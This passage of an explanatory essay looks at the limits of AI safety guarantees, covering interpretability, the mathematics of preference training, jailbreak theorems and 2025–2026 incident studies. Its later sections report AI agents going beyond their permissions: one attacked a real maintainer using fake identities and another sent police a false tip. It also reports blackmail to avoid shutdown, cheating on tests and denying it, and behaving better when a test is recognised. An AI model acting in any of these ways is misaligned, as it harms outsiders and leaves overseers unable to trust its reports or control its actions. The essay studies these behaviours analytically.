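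Knowledge of the weights was still useful as a supplement to sampling. One of the most accurate published entries used a quick calculation to find neurons that are almost always off or almost always on, then concentrated its samples on the rest. The leading contestants published nothing about their methods, so the survey can't explain the best results.

For the second phase, which closed to submissions on 17 October, the organisers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep to give cumulant propagation a better chance. That is reasonable if the purpose is to develop the method, but success on those networks would not show that it works on deep ones, and large language models often have dozens of layers.

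### Evidence or guarantee?

A sceptic can accept all these results and still argue that interpretability provides evidence about a network but not a guarantee. Explanations of trained networks are usually partial, and harmful behaviour may depend on the part that nobody has explained. If ARC's researchers can't account for 11 neurons in a network that compares ten numbers, a regulator shouldn't accept a claim that someone has inspected a language model and found no dangerous mechanism.

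Someone might also hide the mechanism deliberately. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of rewriting a program so that nobody who reads it can feasibly learn more than they could by running it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, accepts that if a model's weights were obfuscated this way, standard analysis of them would be hopeless in the worst case.

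Gross and colleagues provide the best example of interpretability giving a guarantee, since their bounds hold even if their understanding of the network was wrong. The sceptic's claim that interpretability can't give a guarantee applies more strongly to ARC's estimates. Unlike an estimate from a clean random sample, an estimate based on a network's structure has no confidence level unless researchers have shown how accurate the method is for that kind of network. Wu and colleagues did this for random networks, but nobody has done it for trained language models.

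ARC proposes to handle obfuscation by watching the training process and recording each new structure as it appears, before anything can hide it. If the recording took as much compute as the training, the total compute would double, which a developer might accept for a high-stakes system. This method would not help a buyer who has only the finished weights and doesn't trust the supplier. According to the same account, ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate, and continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". The estimators would also need a description of the inputs that real users send and a precise definition of a catastrophe.

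The strongest argument for continuing to study networks' internals is that the weights could provide evidence, even if not proof, that a model behaves well only during tests. More tests of the same kind cannot provide that evidence. A developer who finds an internal mechanism for disclosing donors' details has good reason to stop and investigate, whatever the test results. Finding no such mechanism is much less informative, because current methods leave so much of a large network unexplained.

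## Does training on safety preferences guarantee anything?

Tests, proofs and studies of a network's internals all assess a trained model without changing it. Developers can also try to make the model safer through training, which for language models mostly means preference training. The mathematics of preference training shows how rare harmful responses could become under ideal conditions, and why they would still be possible.

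### From comparisons to a trained model

The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, describe the usual steps:

1. Developers train a language model on examples of instructions and good answers. The result is the reference model.
2. People see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one.
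3. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each response a score *r*, so that preferred responses score higher.
4. Developers adjust the language model to earn higher scores, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

The third step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that people prefer response 1 to response 2 is

1/(1 + exp(*r*₂ − *r*₁))

If the scores differ by 2, people should choose the higher-scoring response about 88 per cent of the time.

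In the fourth step, let π(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the adjusted model gives response *y* to prompt *x*, and π_ref(*y*|*x*) the same for the reference model. Training tries to maximise

average of *r*(*x*,*y*) − *β* × KL(π‖π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*)) over the adjusted model's responses. It is zero if the two models are identical and grows as their response probabilities diverge. The number *β* sets the penalty per unit of divergence. The penalty helps the model keep its general abilities and discourages reward hacking, which means getting high scores for responses that aren't good.

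Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Constitutional AI replaces many of the human comparisons with judgements by a model that applies written principles. *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) treats RLHF, DPO and constitutional AI as versions of the same problem, because each optimises a judgement of whole responses while limiting divergence from a reference model.

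### The ideal result

The best possible solution to this problem has a simple form:

π(*y*|*x*) = π_ref(*y*|*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*,*y*)/*β*)/*Z*

Here *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the best solution, call the right-hand side *q*. Taking logarithms gives *r* = *β* ln(*q*/π_ref) + *β* ln *Z*. If we put this into the quantity that training maximises, π_ref cancels out and leaves

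*β* ln *Z* − *β* × KL(π‖*q*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals *q*.

The exponential of a finite number is always above zero, so every response that the reference model could give remains possible. Suppose the reference model answers a certain prompt harmfully 10 per cent of the time, and the reward model scores harmful answers 10*β* below acceptable ones. Training multiplies the odds of a harmful answer, which were 1 to 9, by exp(−10). The new probability is about 5 in a million. The result depends heavily on where the reference model started:

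| Reward gap | Harmful answer starts at 10% | Harmful answer starts at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 2*β* | 1.5% | 99.3% |
| 5*β* | 0.07% | 87% |
| 10*β* | 5 in a million | 4.3% |
| 20*β* | 0.2 in a billion | 2 in a million |

A rate of five harmful answers in a million is low enough for many purposes. If the charity's agent received 10,000 such prompts a month, it would give a harmful answer about once in 20 months, which is acceptable if the answer is merely rude and staff can apologise. A service that handled a billion such prompts would give about 5,000 harmful answers. A fraudster who could send the prompt 140,000 times would have an even chance of getting at least one. The right-hand column is more worrying, because a reward gap that nearly eliminates harmful answers to one prompt can leave many harmful answers to another.

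The total penalty for diverging from the reference model doesn't by itself prevent complete removal of the response. Reducing its probability from 10 per cent to zero would incur a penalty of *β* ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105*β*, almost exactly the same as the ideal model's penalty. But as the remaining probability shrinks, each further reduction adds more penalty per unit of probability removed, so with a finite reward the ideal model always retains some probability of the response. Designers who want a probability of exactly zero have to block the response by other means, such as a shield layer.

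*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* describes an experiment on the harmful output that remains after training. The researchers put filters around several current models and let the filters check more and more candidate responses. The measured rate of harm fell and then levelled off above zero for every model. However, the researchers identified harm by keywords, so some of the remaining cases may have been harmless text containing the listed words.

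### Can a prompt undo the training?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain assumptions some prompt will always bring back the unwanted behaviour. They score each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and make three main assumptions:

- The model's distribution over text is a mixture of an ill-behaved part, with a small weight *w*, and a well-behaved part, with weight 1 − *w*.
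- The two parts remain distinguishable. After any number of sentences written by the ill-behaved part, the two parts' predictions for the next sentence still differ by a KL divergence of more than *d* on average.
- Whatever the prompt, the ill-behaved part's average score is at most some negative number *γ*.

Then for any small *ε* there is a prompt after which the whole model's average score is below *γ* + *ε*. The prompt needs no more than about

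(ln(1/*w*) + ln(1/*ε*) + ln 4)/*d*

sentences. The proof relies on Bayes' rule. The text so far changes the weights of the two parts, and the second assumption keeps this effect from fading as the text grows.

The required prompt length depends on the logarithm of *w*, so making the ill-behaved part much rarer gives little protection. Wolf and colleagues suggest values of 18 to 30 for ln(1/*w*) and 5 to 20 for *d*, based on experiments with Llama 2 models. If ln(1/*w*) is 18, *d* is 5 and *ε* is 0.1, about four sentences are enough. Making *w* a thousand times smaller adds only 1.4 sentences. Generating *n* responses and keeping the best-behaved one adds only ln(*n*)/*d* sentences. A fixed instruction to behave well, placed before the user's text, helps more, because the required length grows in proportion to the length of the instruction. Wolf and colleagues note that a limit on prompt length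 could in theory protect a model, but a charity's agent needs to be able to read a four-sentence letter.

The claim that some prompt can bring out any behaviour that has a non-zero probability is false without the theorem's assumptions. A program that ignored its prompt and produced a harmful sentence once in a million times would keep that rate whatever anyone typed. It fails the second assumption because its good and bad sentences don't come from parts that make different predictions about later text. Under the ideal formula for preference training, harmful responses remain possible, but they need not come from a persistent, ill-behaved part.

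Real language models respond strongly to their prompts, which makes the assumption more plausible for them, but nobody can extract the two parts from a real model to check it. Wolf and colleagues instead used stand-ins, such as a copy of Llama 2 that they had trained to behave badly. Their third assumption is also strong, because it requires the ill-behaved part to behave badly after every possible prompt. The guarantee covers only the next sentence, but real harm often depends on a longer passage.

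In the same experiments, the estimated *d* was about five times larger for a model after RLHF than before it. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that preference training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out.

### Why the first words change most

Safety training tends to change the beginning of a response much more than the rest. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared an aligned version of Llama 3.1 8B with its base model on harmful requests. The KL divergence between their predictions was about 1.8 for the first few tokens and fell to about 0.5 later. If a response doesn't open with a refusal, the rest therefore depends much more on what the base model would have written.

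Young explains this by asking which word determines the harm. Suppose someone asks the charity's agent who paid for the roof. The agent starts its reply with "Sorry" 80 per cent of the time and "Mrs" 20 per cent. After "Mrs", the next word is equally likely to be the donor's surname or a harmless one. The expected harm is 0.1 before the first word. It drops to 0 after "Sorry" or rises to 0.5 after "Mrs", and then becomes 1 if the next word is the donor's surname or 0 if it is harmless. The first word accounts for 0.04 of the variance in harm and the second for 0.05. Later words don't change whether the agent has disclosed the donor.

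Young proved that the training signal at each position equals the covariance between the expected harm and the direction of weight change that makes the chosen token more likely. Once the expected harm can no longer change, the covariance, and so the signal, is zero. When the opening words decide whether a response is harmful, training to reduce harm therefore concentrates on them, and better optimisation or longer training wouldn't extend it to later words.

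Training can still change later words, despite the proof. Young's analysis of the finished model treats each position as if it had its own parameters, but a real network uses the same weights at every position, so training on the first word can also affect the hundredth. This may partly explain why Bach and colleagues measured 0.5 rather than zero.

Bach and colleagues argue instead that early tokens get a stronger signal in any token-by-token training because they influence every later prediction. Qi, Qiu and colleagues, in *Shallow Preference Signals*, point to the data, where the difference between preferred and rejected responses is often concentrated in the early tokens. Evidence from *ShallowDefend* (2026) fits Young's account better. Its model writes an assessment of the request before deciding whether to answer. The change made by training was spread over the assessment, peaked near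 the decision and faded afterwards, so it had moved to where the outcome was decided.

Young proposes adding a term to the training objective that rewards the model, at every position, for recovering from text that has already gone wrong. In the ideal solution, this adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of recovering. If the base model would recover at a given point 1 per cent of the time, adding 5 raises this to 60 per cent. The improvement has a provable minimum, but only for the kinds of text that the developers included in training, and only if training finds the ideal solution.

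### Guarantees about averages

Some positive results do guarantee something about preference training. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derived exactly how much reward training can gain. At the ideal solution, the gain in average reward is

*β* × (KL(π‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π))

In the 10 per cent example, the two divergences are about 0.105 and 0.895, so the gain is *β*. A direct calculation agrees, since removing a loss of 10*β* that occurs one time in ten gains *β*. No method can gain more with the same KL(π‖π_ref). Developers can estimate this limit before any preference training, usually from fewer than a thousand of the reference model's responses to each prompt.

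Monteiro Paes and colleagues then compared real methods with the limit, using a 7-billion-parameter model for safety and a 1-billion-parameter one for summaries. DPO and two common reinforcement learning algorithms fell well short of the limit. Best-of-*N*, which generates *N* responses and returns the one with the highest score, came close. In the 10 per cent example, best-of-6 would return a harmful answer only if all six were harmful, which has a one-in-a-million chance of happening. Getting close to the limit at its highest rewards took nearly 10,000 responses per prompt, far too many for ordinary use.

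This result limits how much training can improve the average score, so it puts no upper bound on harm. It also means that a developer who has chosen *β* and a reward model can't assume the trained model matches the ideal formula.

Preference training also has a generalisation bound. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, proved that with *n* training prompts the average shortfall from the best possible model shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, so halving it takes about four times as many prompts. Stopping training after a limited number of steps adds a second shortfall. Halving that one takes up to 16 times as many steps with plain gradient ascent, and up to 256 times as many with the stochastic version, which resembles real training.

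Li and colleagues assume that new prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts, and that the training prompts cover the relevant features of the problem increasingly well. They also assume that the true reward is available and is a weighted sum of known features, so their bound doesn't account for errors in a learned reward model. Even when these assumptions hold, a model with a small average shortfall can still have rare but serious failures, as can a model with a low average loss.

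Developers can also treat safety as a constraint instead of one preference among many. Safe RLHF trains a separate cost model to score harm and then maximises reward while keeping the average cost below a limit *c*. Pandit and colleagues replace its shifting trade-off with a fixed penalty:

average reward − *λ* × max(0, average cost − *c*)

A model that respects the limit pays no penalty, so one that breaks it can be the best solution only if the extra reward makes up for the penalty. If *R* is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward, the best solution can exceed the limit by at most *R*/*λ*. With *R* = 1 and *λ* = 1,000, that is 0.001. (Pandit and colleagues use the largest absolute reward in place of *R*, which is too small by up to a factor of two if rewards can be negative.)

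The guarantee covers only the average cost at the exact optimum, and Pandit and colleagues say that it doesn't apply to each response. With a limit of 0.001 on the average, one prompt in 1,000 could still be certain to produce harm. The researchers use a moderate *λ* without calculating the reward range, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the models they trained meet the limit. Human evaluators still preferred those models to earlier ones in about 60 per cent of comparisons. The cost model's output matches human judgements of safety about 92 per cent of the time, and its 8 per cent error rate matters far more than a limit of 0.001.

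### Errors in the reward model

If the reward model overrates a response by *N* relative to the others, the ideal formula multiplies its odds by exp(*N*/*β*). Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times, and the reward model mistakenly scores that answer 1 point above everything else. Training raises the chance of that answer to 2.7 in 10,000 when *β* = 1, and to 69 per cent when *β* = 0.1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that the loss in true reward depends on such exponentials, which explains why training hard against an imperfect reward model often makes the results worse.

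Comparisons also contain little information about how bad a response is. If labellers choose the wrong response in 1 per cent of comparisons, the best-fitting gap in reward is ln 99, or about 4.6, whether the worse response was a little curt or disclosed a donor's address. To turn that into a gap of 10*β*, the developer has to reduce *β* to 0.46, which also magnifies every error. If the labellers never disagree, the best-fitting gap is infinite, so the gap the reward model learns depends on when its training stops. DPO has no separate reward model, but it has the same problem. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, point out that such methods specify only the difference between preferred and rejected responses. If the probability of a preferred answer rises from 1 to 4 per cent and that of a harmful one from 1 to 2 per cent, the comparison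 improves even though the harmful answer has become twice as likely.

Pandit and colleagues show that a cost model trained on both comparisons and absolute labels can rate a harmless response as unsafe simply because other responses were safer. Five responses give ten comparisons but only five labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. To help avoid this, they train their cost model only on labels of whether each response is harmful.

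Averaging several reward models is another common remedy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that it works if the models' errors average out to zero, and that the remaining loss then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models. Averaging does not remove errors that all the models share, much as separately written programs fail on the same difficult inputs. Retraining the reward model as the language model changes can repair some blind spots. However, *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) argues that the usual procedure ignores how the language model's outputs influence the next reward model, and can therefore systematically miss the safe solution.

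Rare prompts cause a further difficulty. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) considers two possible worlds in which different answers are right on a small share of prompts. If that share is one in 1,000, and feedback on those prompts favours opposite answers in the two worlds by only 60 to 40, the expected loss after 10,000 comparisons can still be at least 11 per cent of what is at stake. If someone can identify these prompts, 230 comparisons on them are enough to reduce the loss to 1 per cent. The proved minimum loss shrinks exponentially with more feedback, despite the paper's subtitle, "Why the Gap Always Wins". The gap would be permanent only if people favoured the same answer in both worlds, because their feedback would then contain no information about which answer was right.

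### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

One response to these problems is to stop rewarding a model for the effects of its answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that only estimates how likely statements are to be true. The paper calls the system disinterested because its training does not reward it for what happens after it answers.

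The training data would separate facts from claims. It would record a measurement as a fact, but if a letter says that a roof cost £5,000, it would record only that a particular person wrote this on a particular date. The predictor learns to estimate the probability that the claim is true, given everything else in the data. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, which comes from applying Bayes' rule to a broad prior belief and all the data. Training must never use the results of deployed predictions to choose between versions of the predictor.

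Other software could then use the predictor as a guardrail. Before the charity's agent sent a message, the guardrail would estimate how likely the message was to reveal a donor's identity and block it if the risk was too high.

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its use behind the guardrail would raise the risk of a specified harm above a threshold. They prove that

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell

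They group all possible predictors by how far they are from the target. *R*_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, under the random distribution from which training starts. *C*_bad is the most that training can multiply this share. They expect *R*_shell to be tiny because a predictor would have to underestimate risk on many related questions to cause serious harm. They expect *C*_bad to be modest because training never rewards a predictor for causing harm.

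Suppose a harm required 40 separate underestimates, and a random predictor made each one with a probability of one half. If they were independent, only about one predictor in a trillion would make all 40. Even if training made such predictors a thousand times more common, they would be only one in a billion. But a single flaw, such as a tendency to underrate the risks of unfamiliar chemicals, could cause all 40 underestimates at once. Bengio and colleagues argue that the coordinated patterns needed for harm are rare at every level of error, but they haven't measured how rare they are, or how much more common training makes them, for a real system. The strength of the guarantee depends almost entirely on those two quantities.

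The guarantee assumes that the prior and the data are neutral, and that nobody has chosen the data to steer the outcome. The work does not yet include a finished method for separating facts from claims. The guarantee doesn't cover deliberate misuse, adversarial prompts, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. It also measures harm by the ideal posterior, which may be wrong about a danger that the data doesn't reveal.

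Bengio's organisation, LawZero, presents the work as a "formal safety case" in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), while the paper calls its arguments semi-formal. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, reports that critics doubt the approach would be as sound in practice as in theory and worry that it will arrive too late to matter. The worry about timing is reasonable, because Bengio and his colleagues don't want to start from an existing language model, so someone would have to pay for training from scratch.

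### What a perfect reward model would fix

Some of these limits would remain even if a reward model scored every response correctly. A finite reward would still leave harmful responses possible, as they were before preference training. Wolf and colleagues' theorem would still apply to any model that met its assumptions, with or without preference training. Generalisation bounds would still cover only the average over a stated distribution of prompts, as they do for any learned system. The disinterested predictor also depends on data in this way.

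Learned rewards can overrate harmful responses, and stronger optimisation magnifies this error exponentially. Comparisons record which response people prefer but not how much harm the other would do. A constraint on average cost is reliable only if the model measures that cost accurately. Even with perfect scores, training would still concentrate on the first words of a response, because each response is judged as a whole.

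Preference training therefore doesn't provide a useful bound on its own. The figure of 5 in a million depends on a correct reward gap, a known starting probability and perfect optimisation, and a developer can't take any of these for granted. To claim such a rate for a real model, the developer has to measure it after training, on the kinds of prompts the model will receive.

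## Does trained safe behaviour hold in new situations?

A failure rate measured after training covers only the kinds of situation the testers thought of. Users will create other kinds, and an agent that works for hours on a hard task can get into situations nobody planned for. In experiments and real incidents from 2025 and 2026, safe behaviour carried over to new situations in some cases but not in others.

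### Narrow training with broad effects

A little training on one task can change a model's behaviour on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of answering requests for code with insecure code, without mentioning the flaws. They then asked it eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, such as calls for violence or for AI to dominate people. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The researchers had picked the eight questions themselves, and the rate was about 6 per cent on a broader set fixed in advance.

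The effect almost disappeared when the users in the training examples said they needed the insecure code for a class on computer security, so the code alone didn't cause the change. In another version, the researchers trained the model to write insecure code only if the prompt contained a particular phrase. The model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the phrase was present and almost never otherwise, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found very few of them.

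Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect from bad medical, financial and sporting advice. The rate of misaligned answers reached 40 per cent, and one affected model had only half a billion parameters. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) offers an explanation. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with morally dubious characters in the original training text, and showed that strengthening or weakening it made misaligned answers more or less common. On this account, the model learns from insecure code what sort of character to play, and that character affects the rest of its behaviour. Training on just a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour.

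Ordinary training can cause the same problem by accident if it rewards cheating. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to sabotage code and cooperate with malicious users. Standard safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. If the charity tested its agent only in conversation, it would miss a problem like this.

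The same researchers found that more varied safety training did generalise, as did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. A model told this still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to other misconduct.

### A cybersecurity test that reached real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, an agent went beyond the test and took action against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its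 43 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the test. It then used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who approves changes, to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The rate of nine in 43 doesn't apply to ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also implied that no permitted solution existed. This can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive outsiders, and AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told.

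### What the replays changed

Mythos 5 had written that the maintainer was a simulated character. If this mistake caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by restarting the run just before the model submitted the malicious code. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. A simulator produced the results of the model's actions, so the replays put nobody at risk.

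With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet with all 16 additions it still continued the attack in all 25 runs, which supports a rate of at least 89 per cent in this set-up. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 runs. That is a large improvement, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent.

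Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions. Six of the seven models compared often continued an attack that they said, when asked, would harm real people. The seventh, Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, didn't attack. The size of the gap depends on the question, though. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap.

Mythos 5 also gave bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. The most common, in about 90 per cent of its answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers also keep such files. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that would let the task continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured it, but they did not have enough information about Anthropic's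 training to check.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that when Anthropic replayed the run from early points, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time. This fell to 13 per cent after Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. Once the attack was under way, Mythos 5 stopped on its own in only 2 per cent of replays, or 5 per cent when the transcript was edited to show that the developers were real. Anthropic suggests that a kind of "momentum" builds up.

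The AISI additions may have had so little effect because they came when the model was about to submit the code. But Anthropic edited the model's reasoning and AISI edited a summary of facts, so the two experiments differ in more than timing. If momentum is real, an outside check before an agent starts on a risky plan will do more good than a warning halfway through.

Testers also can't rely on asking a model what it has done. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in another AISI test cheated on cyber tasks and that most didn't admit it when asked. In tests where a model continued sabotage begun earlier in a task, UK AISI compared the model's private reasoning with what it told the user. The two conflicted in 65 per cent of cases for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, against 5 to 8 per cent for two older Claude models.

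### A form that nobody had mentioned

An agent can also do something plainly wrong that no instruction forbids. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists several kinds of unwanted behaviour, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and the model submitted the page's form for sending tips to the police.

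On 18 July 2026 the model submitted an invented tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". The police system flagged the tip as spam and nobody investigated it. Anthropic didn't discover the incident until 28 September.

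Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. That makes the case less sinister than the attack on the software project, but not much easier to prevent by testing. A person given the same instructions would hardly need a separate rule against false murder tips. Developers rely on training to supply this sort of judgement where the written rules don't cover a situation, but here it failed to do so. Random web pages also vary so much that a tester could easily check 1,000 without finding a police form.

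Anthropic could have prevented the tip without foreseeing it by letting the agent read web pages but not submit anything, though the agent then couldn't have done tasks that require submitting a form. Anthropic took a similar approach afterwards, cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

### Do newer models behave better?

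To find out how common such attacks are, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each with a stated target and with outsiders whom the agent had no permission to touch. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to one of the outsiders:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
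| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

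The attack rate fell from 60 per cent of runs for Mythos 5 to one run in 300 for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's replays of the original incident also suggest improvement, since its newer models began the attack in only 0 to 13 per cent of them. Over the same period, the rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0 for GPT-5.5 to 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5's stated reasons for stopping were mostly practical obstacles, so its rate of 0 may reflect limited ability more than restraint. Opus 4.8 also ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs, and might have attacked more often in longer ones.

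Some training methods have improved behaviour well beyond the situations used in training. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 to reason, before acting, about written principles against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from a user. On 26 evaluations unlike those in training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

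Developers can also correct a specific failure once they know about it. In 2025 Anthropic ran a test in which Claude Opus 4 read a fictional company's emails and learned that it was about to be shut down. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the model resorted to blackmail in up to 96 per cent of the relevant scenarios. By May 2026 Anthropic said it had fixed this "agentic misalignment", according to Rogelberg's *‘Maybe me too’* (2026). The AISI incident happened about two months later, so a model can stop failing in one set of scenarios and still fail seriously in another.

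Serious failures seem to be very rare across everything these models do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training and other sources. It found four cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, or about one in 120 million, and no other incidents of similar or worse severity. An earlier search of 141,000 transcripts, limited to cyber evaluations in which Claude might have had internet access, had found three of the four, or one in 47,000.

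The failure rate depends on which situations the searchers count, so neither figure is the model's failure rate in general. Most of the 481 million gave Claude no opportunity to break into anything. The search also relied partly on Claude to review transcripts. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed one of the four incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

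### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

A less reassuring possible explanation for the falling rates in newer Claude models is evaluation awareness, meaning that a model recognises when it is being tested. In the 100 challenges, Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned that the task might be an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, while the newer Claude models' reasoning did so much more often. When the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, Mythos 5 identified it as an alignment test 45 per cent of the time, and the newer models did so even more often.

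Schoen and colleagues found that making o3 more aware of being evaluated led it to act covertly less often, and making it less aware had the opposite effect. Some of the fall from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent may therefore come from better recognition of tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about how far better training explains the newer models' results. The AISI researchers say they can't separate the effects of better training from those of test recognition with the evidence they have. That seems right, because a model that remarks on a test might have behaved just as well without noticing it.

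A related kind of awareness can raise the measured rate. In 89 per cent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. It may have attacked more freely because nothing appeared to be at stake, in which case 32 per cent is an overestimate. But Mythos 5 attacked a real person while describing that person as simulated, so testers shouldn't excuse an attack just because the model called its surroundings fake.

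Tests can't distinguish a model that is always safe from one that is safe whenever it is tested, so the value of a clean result depends on how reliably the model recognises tests. Suppose the charity thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its agent behaves well only when it recognises a test. If such an agent would recognise every test, the charity's estimate should still be 10 per cent after a million clean tests.

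Suppose such an agent would fail to recognise one test in 20, and would misbehave in half of those. Each test would then have a 2.5 per cent chance of exposing it. After 100 clean tests, Bayes' rule reduces the charity's 10 per cent to about 0.9 per cent. If the agent recognised every test, even a million clean results would leave the figure at 10 per cent.

The same reasoning weakens the best result in the table. Opus 5.5's 300 clean runs were three runs of each of 100 scenarios. If all 300 were independent, they would support an upper limit of about 1 per cent on its attack rate in such challenges. If the repeats add no information, the limit is 3 per cent. If the model also recognised the test in 90 of the scenarios, only ten would show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and the limit would be about 26 per cent.

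### What 25 scenarios can support

The security company Gray Swan began publishing its own measurements of cheating by AI agents in December 2026. Across the 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. The two worst models were Grok 4.7, at 50.9 per cent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8 per cent.

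Differences this large can help someone choose a model for similar tasks. Sampling error could not plausibly make a model that cheats half the time appear to cheat only once in 125 runs. Gray Swan can also repeat the same scenarios with each new release to see whether the cheating rate falls.

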